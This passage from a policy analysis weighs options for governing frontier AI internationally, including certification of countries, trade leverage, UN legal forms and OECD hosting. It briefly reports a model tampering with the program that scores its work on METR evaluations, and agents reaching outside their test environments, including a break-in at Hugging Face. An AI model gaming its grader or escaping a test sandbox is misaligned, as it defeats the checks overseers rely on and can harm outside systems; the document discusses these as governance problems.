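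This rule does not affect a country that does not regulate frontier models. The agreement also covers goods, but developers sell much of their AI as an online service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are looser. A weak international standard could even make it harder for a country to adopt a stricter one, because its trading partners could ask why the international standard was not enough.

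The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum safety standards for civil flights, and since 1999 it has audited how well governments supervise their airlines. Its auditors check a country's aviation law, inspectors and licensing, and how its authorities deal with known problems. ICAO publishes the results and flags serious concerns, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Other governments decide how to respond. After an audit of Thailand in 2015 revealed serious problems, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating later that year.

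The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that combats money laundering, combines peer review with public lists. Assessors from other countries check whether a country's laws meet FATF's recommendations and whether they work in practice. FATF puts countries with serious gaps on a "grey list" and the worst cases on a "black list". Banks abroad then examine customers from listed countries more closely, which makes payments slower and more expensive. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and changed many of its laws to get off it.

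Peer review has had less effect on the United States, whose banks and currency other countries need. In 2016, FATF's assessors gave it their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not put it on the grey list. At the start of 2021, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners. In 2025, the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

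ICAO and FATF judge countries and leave the penalties to others. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing the same for AI. (Two of the 12 authors worked at Microsoft.) An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. The arrangement would not cover military or intelligence projects.

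For frontier models, the proposal sketches three kinds of licence, which each country would issue itself:

- A developer would need a licence to train or release a model above a set amount of computation, for example 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It would have to describe the training data, the procedure and the hardware before it starts.
- A company that trains models on a large scale would need a licence of its own, which would depend on its security and its past compliance.
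- A data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need one. Its operator could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

Trade restrictions would give the certificate its value. Members would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. In the stronger version of the proposal, a country qualifies for a certificate only if its own law contains these restrictions.

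That condition addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that every country would rather leave the burden of enforcement to the others. Under the stronger version, enforcement is the default, and members that wanted to avoid it would have to change the rules together.

National regulators would inspect the companies, unlike in the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own inspectors. Trager and colleagues chose national inspection because international inspectors could pick up trade secrets and pass them to a rival country. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The organisation would also help countries meet the standard. ICAO did this after it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

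Secrecy also makes standards harder to write, because the people who write them need to know how the newest models work, and the countries where developers are based have good reasons not to share that information. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country could recommend a standard without giving the technical explanation, but they admit that this would persuade fewer other countries.

### When a major developer country stays out

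The threat of exclusion is stronger when the group making it is stronger. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, China has 15 per cent and all other countries together have 10 per cent, according to the UN panel's figures in The Standard.

| Who stays out | Members' share of this computing power | Strongest pressure available | Main weakness |
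|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85% | Denying advanced chips and access to rich markets | China already faces chip controls, and its open models can spread anyway |
| United States | 25%, more than half of it in China | Denying chipmaking equipment and access to members' markets | Members depend on American AI and, in many cases, on American defence |
| Both | 10% | Access to members' markets, above all the EU | Members would cut themselves off from most frontier models |

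These shares are only a rough guide to bargaining power, because they reflect where the computers are, and a company can rent computing power abroad. They also leave out the size of consumer markets, where the EU and Japan count for much more than they do in supercomputers.

If China were the only country to stay out, members would have most of the computing power and most of the rich customers. But the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, so China already bears much of the penalty for staying out. A promise to lift the controls would be a better inducement than a threat to keep them, but the proposal doesn't offer one. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, because governments also restrict exports for other reasons. China could therefore accept the safety rules and pass the assessment without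 getting the chips.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, argued that export controls leave less room for cooperation and may erode the lead of the countries that impose them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the certification proposal, which relies on export controls. The two positions are compatible if the controls on a country end once it meets the safety standard, but the Chinese government would have to believe that the controls will end.

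An import ban would also miss many Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can then download and run it. Nor can customs officers see which model a foreign engineer used to write the software in an imported car. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and say that export controls would have to evolve.

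If the United States stayed out, members would have a quarter of this computing power. To enforce their own rules, they would have to ban products that contain American AI, including office software and cloud services that their companies and ministries use every day. They do have leverage over American developers, because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips. But the Netherlands and Taiwan both depend on the United States for their security, so it seems very unlikely that either government would cut off Nvidia because the US government had declined to apply for a certificate.

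The risk continues after a country has joined. Trager and colleagues warn that, under the stronger version of the proposal, the departure of one key market could lead others to follow, leaving at best the weaker version in place. The United States could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a standard.

A certification scheme could still put pressure on most of the world without China, but without the United States it would have little force against the developers that matter most. This is an argument for starting from American rules, as Demis Hassabis proposed in July 2026, although other countries would then have less say over the standard.

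The pressure should work best on countries that want an AI industry but cannot build one alone. A Gulf state that plans large data centres needs imported chips and foreign customers, and would probably adopt the standards to keep access to both. Its participation would help even if it trains no frontier models yet, because developers could not escape the rules by moving there.

Pressure can also work on a single company whose government does not take part. An American developer that sells in the EU has to follow EU law even if the American government objects. Certifying countries rather than companies would lose some of this influence, because careful and careless developers in an uncertified country would both be shut out of the market. A careful developer could lobby its government to join, but could not earn access through its own conduct.

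An exception for companies that accept direct monitoring would solve this problem. Trager and colleagues mention the option of tying trade access to company-level monitoring, but warn that it could make the national certificate less attractive.

Trade restrictions fail most clearly before a model goes on sale. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and the other serious incidents that Biometric Update lists for 2026 also came before the systems reached customers. An import ban would not have prevented any of them. A company could also keep its most capable model for internal research and lose no exports. Limits on chip exports affect this earlier stage, but only in countries that must import their chips.

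### Whether the science is ready for standards

AI capabilities cannot yet be measured well enough to make capability thresholds worth enforcing, even if governments had a way to enforce them.

The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, for example by tampering with the program that marks its work. The estimate is lower if these attempts count as failures than if they count as successes.

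The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If a standard required extra safeguards for models that scored 40 hours or more, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under one scoring method and covered under the other two. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards could choose the method that exempts the model and reasonably argue that a model that cheated has not done the task. A regulator could argue, just as reasonably, that a model able to defeat its own test needs more safeguards.

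Computing power is easier to measure and could serve as a substitute, but a fixed threshold would miss more capable models as algorithms improve. If better algorithms make training ten times as efficient, a developer can achieve with 10<sup>23</sup> operations what used to take 10<sup>24</sup>, and an equally capable model drops below the threshold in the certification proposal. Trager and colleagues would adjust the threshold over time. Regulators could estimate the gain in efficiency from the computing power and test results of finished models, without seeing the secret algorithms, but only after those models had been built.

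When the science on a subject is still unsettled, an ISO or IEC committee can register an emerging technology as preliminary work with no target date. The item lapses if nobody turns it into a formal proposal within 24 months.

But much of what a safety standard could require does not depend on measuring capability. It could specify who has to approve a release, how long a developer keeps its test records and who can shut down a group of agents. It could also require a check that a test environment is cut off from the internet. In one of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's systems reached outside organisations during an evaluation because a configuration error had given them internet access. A check before each test might have caught the error without anyone having to agree on how capable the models were. AI safety institutes could try out such checks before a standards body adopts them.

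Countries can also start reporting AI incidents before they agree on a single measure of AI safety. Under ICAO's rules, countries investigate air accidents and share their findings, and they did not first have to agree on a single measure of aircraft safety. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, wants cooperation on AI to begin with cross-border incident reporting and comparable test methods.

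Current figures on AI incidents show why common reporting rules would help. Zeng and colleagues, using data from an OECD monitor, report that documented incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so part of the increase may reflect more press coverage. If companies had to report certain events by a deadline and on a common form, researchers could tell whether incidents were actually increasing. The reports would also give them better evidence for the capability tests that are now unreliable.

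A company can keep every record that standards of this kind require and still release a dangerous model, because whoever approves the release has to judge the danger with the same poor measurements. Governments would also need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report define even loss of control differently. A first list of incidents could be limited to events that are easy to recognise, such as an agent gaining access to a computer system outside its test.

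A reporting standard could reduce the problem with time horizons by requiring developers to publish a model's result under every common way of scoring cheating, and the number of attempts in which the model cheated. A government would then see all three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and could choose which one triggers its safeguards, instead of leaving that choice to the developer.

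## Placing the new body in the United Nations

Even a modest safety standard, such as a common form for reporting incidents, needs an organisation to collect the reports and revise the form. Most of the appeals leaders made in the autumn of 2026 pointed to the United Nations, or at least to its members. But a body can belong to the UN in three legally different ways, which require different kinds of agreement between governments and give different people control over the budget and the choice of a head.

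### The legal forms

The easiest route is a General Assembly resolution, because abstentions do not count in the vote and no parliament has to ratify the resolution. The Assembly created the AI panel this way. In 2025 it also set up a permanent Global Mechanism for cybersecurity to replace a series of temporary groups, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

The Assembly can pay for such a body out of the UN's regular budget, to which all members contribute on a fixed scale, or leave it to raise donations. The Secretary-General usually appoints the head, though for some senior posts the Assembly elects the Secretary-General's nominee, as it does for the executive director of the UN Environment Programme. The weakness of this form is that members have few obligations to the new body. They have signed no treaty, so it can ask a government for information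 about an AI model but cannot demand it. A later majority in the Assembly can also change its mandate or close it.

A specialised agency begins with a treaty that serves as its constitution. Governments negotiate the treaty, and each country then ratifies it under its own law. The treaty also sets how many countries must ratify it before it takes effect. The World Health Organization (WHO) needed 26 UN members. The agency and the UN then conclude a relationship agreement, which the General Assembly must approve. Members pay into a budget separate from the UN's and choose the agency's head themselves. At the ITU, member states elect the secretary-general at a conference every four years.

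Such an agency can have real powers, because every member has consented to them. Members can also leave, as the United States left the WHO in January 2026. Governments can start with another form and adopt this one later. The UN Industrial Development Organization, which the General Assembly created by resolution in 1966, became a specialised agency with its own constitution in 1985.

A framework convention is a treaty too, but it creates a series of negotiations rather than a large organisation. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* mentions the UN climate convention as the model. The Assembly opened negotiations on the climate convention with a resolution in 1990, and 50 countries had to ratify the convention before it took effect. The countries that ratified it, called parties, normally meet once a year as a conference of the parties. They review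 how the convention is working and negotiate protocols, which are further treaties with specific duties. The parties fund a secretariat, and the UN Secretary-General appoints its head after consulting their representatives.

A country can join a framework convention without joining any of its protocols. The United States ratified the climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which would have limited its emissions. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave the convention. An AI convention might attract reluctant governments in the same way, but the demanding safety standards would probably be in protocols that those governments could decline.

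| Form | What creates it | Who pays | Who chooses the head | What it can require of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body created by resolution | A majority vote in the General Assembly | All UN members through the regular budget, donors, or both | Usually the Secretary-General, sometimes with the Assembly | Almost nothing |
| Specialised agency | A treaty, once enough states ratify it, and an agreement with the UN | The agency's members | The agency's members | Whatever its constitution allows |
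| Framework convention | A treaty, once enough states ratify it; an Assembly resolution often opens the talks | The parties | In the climate convention, the Secretary-General after consulting the parties | General duties; specific ones only for states that join a protocol |

### The agency that the UN's advisers did not recommend

Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023. Its members considered whether the world needed an AI agency, but their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend one for the time being. It proposed lighter institutions instead, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both the following year (UNRIC, *The artificial intelligence we want*). The advisers also wanted a small AI office in the UN. Guterres welcomed that idea in a May 2024 speech as a "light structure" to coordinate the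 work (reprinted in the Daily Tribune, *AI rules, safety, guardrails needed*, 2024).

The advisers were cautious for two main reasons. They did not know whether the hopeful or the alarming forecasts about AI would come true, so they concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities. They also expected practical difficulties in building a large international institution and thought a network of light bodies could adapt more easily. But they wrote that governments might later need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

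Uncertainty about risk is a weaker reason now than it was in 2024, because of incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But the practical difficulties have grown, because the UN is shorter of money and the United States, which supported UN work on AI in 2024, now opposes it.

Another argument against an agency is in Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay from about the time the advisory body began its work. Autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition for human rights, and poor countries' access to AI for development, and he doubted a single agency could deal with all three. He preferred to let existing UN bodies handle AI within their own fields. He also thought a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would suit AI badly, because private companies play a much larger part in AI than in nuclear technology and governments agree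 less about the dangers of AI than about nuclear proliferation.

These objections apply mainly to an agency for AI in general. Nabil objected to an organisation without a specific mandate, but most of the institutions that leaders proposed in 2026 would have a mandate to work on the safety of the most capable models. His point about disagreement is harder to answer, because governments that rank the dangers differently will also disagree about which models a UN body should examine.

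### What the Global Dialogue produced

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations. It cannot adopt binding rules, so there was no reason to expect it to produce a standard.

Its clearest result was attendance. Guterres said in November that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported. That number is very high, but it is consistent with an earlier count. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) cites a World Economic Forum finding that 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on governing AI, and that only seven, all of them developed, belonged to every one.

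Alongside the Dialogue, the UN is supporting a network of centres that helps countries build AI skills and capacity. More than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by mid-July, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). By November the network had 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). These centres could eventually test models in local languages, which developers often neglect. But attending the Dialogue or nominating a centre did not commit a government to any duty over the models its companies build.

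### The Call for Control asks governments to explore

In the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026, the leaders ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution". Press reports have made the Call sound stronger by adding two points that are not in this text. According to The Straits Times, the signatories want "binding" international oversight, and Hindustan Times (2026) wrote that the new institution would come under the UN framework.

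The request is addressed to UN member states, but an institution outside the UN would fit its wording equally well. The leaders use the word "mandatory" only for the pre-release testing that they want companies to build into their safety protocols. They ask governments to develop and coordinate common standards and to share reports of serious incidents.

The 22 signatories at launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The group is more varied than the usual circle of rich democracies and includes Kenya, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It included none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The absence of the United States and China was predictable, but that of Britain and France was less so, since both had hosted AI summits. France has since promoted its own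 appeal, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron said in November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica.

Guterres welcomed the Finnish and Norwegian initiative on the day of its launch and repeated its request for an institution (WAM, 2026). His support gives the Call a connection to the UN that its wording lacks. The Call required little of its signatories, because a government can explore an institution for years without agreeing to create one.

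### Singapore's case for a UN convention

Singapore's prime minister signed the Call, and five days later its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention to the General Assembly as one option among several. He gave the UN a central role because it is the only top-level institution with universal membership, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He argued that any lasting arrangement must give every country a meaningful role, including those without advanced models, great wealth or strong armies.

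The best reason for choosing the UN is that nearly every country belongs to it. An agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a computer in any country, and most countries have no say over how the test is run. Balakrishnan compared common safeguards to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in New York, Beijing and Singapore. The comparison fits incident reports and emergency contacts, which become more useful as more countries join. It fits testing before release less well, because a few countries have nearly all the developers and could do most of the testing themselves.

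Balakrishnan told reporters that it was too early to conclude whether a convention was necessary. In the same speech he called for flexible coalitions of states that go ahead when they are willing and able, and let others join later. Applied to AI, this would mean a treaty that starts with a limited number of parties and does not wait for the United States or China.

Some legislators want to move faster. Biometric Update reported that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network that endorsed Singapore's idea. The signatories asked for a General Assembly resolution to start negotiations. Negotiators would then have to decide whether countries must recognise each other's model evaluations, and whether the new body has its own enforcement powers or leaves enforcement to national governments.

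### Bridgetown and the one-year appeal

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states there to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In allAfrica's account he also called more cautiously for them to "begin discussions", and whether a year is enough depends on which he meant. The contents he proposed for the framework included common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help applying these measures.

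Guterres did not ask for a treaty. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the organisers wanted common principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems, and did not intend the summit to produce a treaty or adopt binding rules. Such a framework is easier to accept than a convention, but a government could also adapt it until very little of it was left.

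The summit gave concrete reasons to include small countries. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants her government to be able to cut off access to a foreign company's model in an emergency, and thinks buyers should make this a condition of the sale. She also agreed that a laboratory should have to pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. A small country on its own has little chance of getting such terms from a large AI company, and it would also struggle to respond to an attack. High-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures that Mediafax reported.

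Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there, but he conceded that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are not properly equipped to deal with the shift of power from states to a few companies. The summit did more for the UN's legitimacy than for its ability to deal with that shift. The summit's final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that the document contains no firm pledges of money and that nothing suggests Washington or Beijing made commitments.

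### American opposition

The American government objects to the UN as a venue as well as to particular rules. At the Security Council in September 2025, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI (Nonzero, *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*). Washington argued that countries should keep control of their own AI policies (Digital Watch, *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*). AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and blamed bureaucracy and central control for holding back adoption of the technology.

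Eight days before the New Delhi speech, the United States had forced a recorded vote on the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel. The result was 117 in favour and two against, with Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The 117 countries in favour made up only about 60 per cent of the UN's membership, because 72 countries did not take part.

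The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, not regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

Spain's representative replied that AI makes countries dependent on each other and so demands rules that no state can build alone. Uruguay, speaking for developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote at all and asked for fair inclusion in shaping the rules. The American objection fits the panel poorly because the panel has no power to regulate anyone. It applies much better to an institution with standards and verification, like the kind the Call describes.

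American policy on AI at the UN has changed before. In 2024 the United States initiated the General Assembly's first resolution on AI and also voted for a resolution on military AI. At the next session it voted against a similar resolution on military AI, together with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A future administration could change course again and join a UN institution that had started without the United States, provided that the founding text lets latecomers in on reasonable terms.

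Even the current administration is open to some cooperation. In June 2026 an under secretary of state, Jacob Helberg, saw possible benefits in working with partners on some issues, and American officials were talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In September the United States agreed with China on a narrow arrangement for AI incidents. Two days before the announcement, Kratsios had told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

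Washington therefore looks most likely to cooperate on incident reporting, but with partners it chooses and outside any UN framework. A scientific panel can still do its job, but a UN safety standard would have much less value without American consent. AEI concludes more broadly that any UN resolution would be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China declined to comply. That seems about right for limits on frontier models, but it goes too far for reporting rules, which would still help the countries that follow them.

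### Money

The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget under the agreed scale, and administrations of both parties have varied over the decades in how promptly they paid, according to the Stimson Center's *How to Deal with Trump at UNGA 80*. The General Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, less than the year before. In January 2026 Secretary-General Guterres warned member states that unpaid contributions could lead to the UN's financial collapse.

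The UN's only formal penalty for members that do not pay is the loss of their vote in the General Assembly, which applies under Article 19 of its Charter once a country's debt reaches two full years of contributions. A large contributor can therefore stay more than a year behind and keep its vote. A new AI body funded from the UN's regular budget would compete with peace missions and human rights work for money that may arrive late or not at all.

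Supporters can answer that a small body does not cost much. If a secretariat for reporting incidents needed $20 million a year, the American share would be $4.4 million, which a few other governments could easily cover. A specialised agency or a convention would also have its own budget, so its members could fund it even if the UN's finances got worse. The Assembly can also let a body run on donations, as the scientific panel largely does, although donors can stop paying at any time.

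This answer is convincing for a panel, a secretariat or a reporting system, but not for the larger plans. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, which is not far below the UN's annual regular budget. Berliner Zeitung reported that the Bridgetown declaration names no donors for the fund. A body that inspected data centres or tested every frontier model would also have to compete for expensive staff with the companies it checks.

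### Weak texts and divided votes

AEI argues that AI changes too quickly for institutions that seek consensus among many countries to keep up. It also suspects that the UN will mix AI safety with the fair distribution of AI's benefits and do neither well. The Bridgetown summit partly supports this suspicion, since it was about AI safety but ended with a document largely about investment in poorer countries. But governments have little reason to join a safety framework that gives them nothing, and they may take part only if they receive help with testing and computing power.

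The UN's talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. Nabil recounts that in 2023 five countries, including India and Russia, voted against a non-binding resolution on these weapons, and eight, including China, abstained. In November 2026 the governments negotiating in Geneva extended their talks to 2028. Weapons are probably the hardest case, because governments want to keep them for their own use. Most current UN work on AI leaves out the military side for that reason. A civilian safety body would avoid only part of this problem, because armies and hospitals can use the same frontier model.

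UN bodies can produce weak results whether they decide by consensus or by vote. The climate conference works by consensus because its parties never agreed on a voting rule, so a few determined governments can delay or soften a decision. The General Assembly can vote, which lets a majority keep strong wording that a minority dislikes, but the minority is free to ignore the resulting text. Negotiators at the UN therefore often have to choose between a softer text that the important countries accept and a firmer one that some of them reject.

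The Assembly can split over AI, as a vote in November 2026 showed. Russia proposed a draft resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

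The draft affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. It excludes military uses, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН*. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused the Western states that voted against the draft of trying to delay important decisions. But many Western states had welcomed the panel in February, so they probably objected to Russia's role at least as much as to supporting the panel.

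The 79 votes were 58 per cent of the votes for and against, enough for an ordinary resolution but short of the 91 needed for a two-thirds majority. Two-thirds is also the default rule when an international conference adopts the text of a treaty. A bloc of this size could therefore open negotiations on an AI convention, but it could not adopt a text without winning over some of its opponents.

The UN's convention on cybercrime began in almost the same way. In December 2019 Russia won a vote to start the negotiations by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, against Western opposition. The opponents then took part to influence the text, and five years later the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote. Britain and the EU signed it when it opened for signature in October 2025, while the United States did not. A UN treaty can therefore survive a divided first vote. But Western governments joined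 the cybercrime talks partly because they did not want Russia to write the rules, and an AI process might have to rely on the same motive.

### The UN's next decisions

The full General Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December. It also plans an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, which Biometric Update describes as an attempt to build political support for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. Governments can state positions at an informal meeting but cannot adopt a resolution, so the plenary could not open negotiations on Singapore's convention even if every speaker supported them.

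Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He intends to recommend that his successor make control of AI a priority, according to Mediafax, but the successor does not have to adopt his one-year deadline. Governments could continue to pursue the proposal even if the next Secretary-General does not favour it. One of them would have to propose a resolution that sets up a negotiating committee, gives it a subject narrower than AI in general, and specifies whether it may vote when consensus fails.

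## Placing the new body in the OECD

Governments that do not want to wait for the General Assembly could place the new body in the OECD. The OECD already has staff who work on AI policy, includes the United States as a member, and in 2024 took over an international AI body that had struggled on its own.

### Committee, agency or hosted secretariat

The simplest form is a committee. The OECD Council, where every member country has a seat, creates the committee and sets its mandate. The committee's members decide by consensus, and the OECD's core budget covers the staff. Non-member countries can take part by invitation, often for a fee. A committee can draft a Recommendation or a Decision, but only the Council can adopt it, so non-member countries that helped write a standard have no vote on the final text.

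An agency has more independence. OECD countries created the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974 through a Council decision and a separate treaty. The treaty binds members to duties such as holding oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. The IEA's governing board decides many questions by majority vote, weighted partly by each country's past oil use, but it needs unanimity to impose new obligations. If an AI agency weighted votes by computing power in the same way, the United States could block almost any decision.

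The IEA's treaty limits membership to OECD countries, which became an obstacle when India asked for full membership in 2023. The founders of an AI agency could write a looser rule. The Nuclear Energy Agency, also part of the OECD, has admitted Argentina, which is not an OECD member.

A body keeps the most freedom if the OECD only hosts its secretariat. The OECD provides offices, employment contracts and financial rules, while the body chooses its own members and voting rules. The Financial Action Task Force, whose members include China and India, has this arrangement. But the hosting agreement can expire.

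| Form | Who can join | Who pays | How members decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | All OECD countries; others by invitation | The OECD's core budget, plus fees from outsiders | By consensus |
| Agency | Depends on its founding text; in the IEA, only OECD countries | The agency's members | Under the agency's own rules; in the IEA, often by weighted majority |
| Hosted secretariat | Any country the body admits | The body's members | Under the body's own rules |

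### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began as a separate body with a secretariat at the OECD. Canada and France had wanted an AI version of the IPCC. When they presented the plan at the G7 summit in Biarritz, every member except the United States supported it, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024).

The Trump administration joined the new body in 2020, in part to influence it and to build a coalition that would isolate China. The administration insisted on a new name because the original one, the International Panel on AI, sounded too much like the climate panel. It also supported a secretariat at the OECD. The renamed body, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), started that year with 15 founding members, including India, Singapore and the EU.

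But Canada and France had not really wanted an OECD body. They set up expert centres in Montreal and Paris that organised all the working groups, so other members felt that the two founders were in control. Funding was also a problem, because the founders had attracted members by letting them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and because governments find it hard to fund another government's research centre. Staff turnover was high. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

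Members also disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many experts joined because they expected to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries wanted to keep policy for government officials at places like the OECD, and expected GPAI to supply practical tools. It produced few useful results, while the OECD's own expert network wrote a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a method for tracking incidents. (The author of the Brookings piece is a former OECD director, so the comparison may be somewhat generous to the OECD.)

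The hosting agreement expired at the end of 2023. GPAI (2024) reported in a concept note for its ministers that talks on a new agreement had failed and that members had extended the old one by six months. A working group proposed either keeping the structure and moving the secretariat out of the OECD, or merging with the OECD's AI work. GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March 2024, and ministers announced it in New Delhi that July.

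The merger solved the funding problem. A single secretariat, funded mainly from the OECD's core budget, replaced two. Countries outside the OECD would pay a proposed fee of €20,000 a year, down from €54,000. GPAI grew from 29 members to 44 countries (OECD, 2024), although most of the newcomers were OECD members that joined automatically. Six countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and Singapore, joined the OECD's AI work.

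These six take part on an "equal footing", with the same say as OECD countries over the work programme, publications and new members. But none of them sits on the OECD Council, which adopts the partnership's budget as part of the overall OECD budget.

The experts lost the most influence. The centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo became observers in the plenary, the meeting of all members, and each got one seat on a steering group that cannot make decisions. A report can carry GPAI's name only if the plenary approves it by consensus, so any one government can block it. GPAI does not fund other projects, but it lets experts pursue them under a related brand after members have had three weeks to comment.

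A scientific panel could not do its job under these rules, because any member could block a finding about its own companies. GPAI's members would have to exempt the panel from plenary approval, much as the General Assembly let the UN panel control its own text.

GPAI's early trouble is weaker evidence against hosting the new body at the OECD. Canada and France launched GPAI before its members had agreed on who would pay, who would direct the experts and what the experts were supposed to do. Founders could make the same mistakes at the UN or in a standalone organisation.

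### The AI Principles

OECD countries adopted their AI Principles in May 2019. A month later, leaders of the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles based on them, as the OECD notes. Governments that adhere to the Principles agree to promote AI that respects human rights and is transparent, secure, safe and accountable. When the OECD revised the text in 2024, it added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

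The OECD counted 47 adherents at the time of that revision, including the EU and non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Ukraine. GPAI members that had not formally adhered had accepted the same wording in the partnership's terms of reference.

A developer could not use the Principles as a safety standard, because they do not specify a test that a model must pass or a result it must achieve. But the OECD's careful drafting has influenced binding law. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, so a text that began as soft law now helps decide which products the Act covers.

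### Sixty reports that nobody checks

The OECD also runs the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 agreed on in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies apply the code. After a pilot in 2024, the OECD opened the framework in February 2025 and released a simpler version in May 2026.

OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists seven themes under which organisations answer questions. The themes are how they identify and evaluate risks, how they manage risks and secure their systems, what they disclose to the public, internal governance and incidents, ways to identify AI-generated content, research and investment, and work that serves wider human interests. The 2026 version of the questionnaire combines tick boxes with written answers, which makes it easier to count how many organisations report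 a practice.

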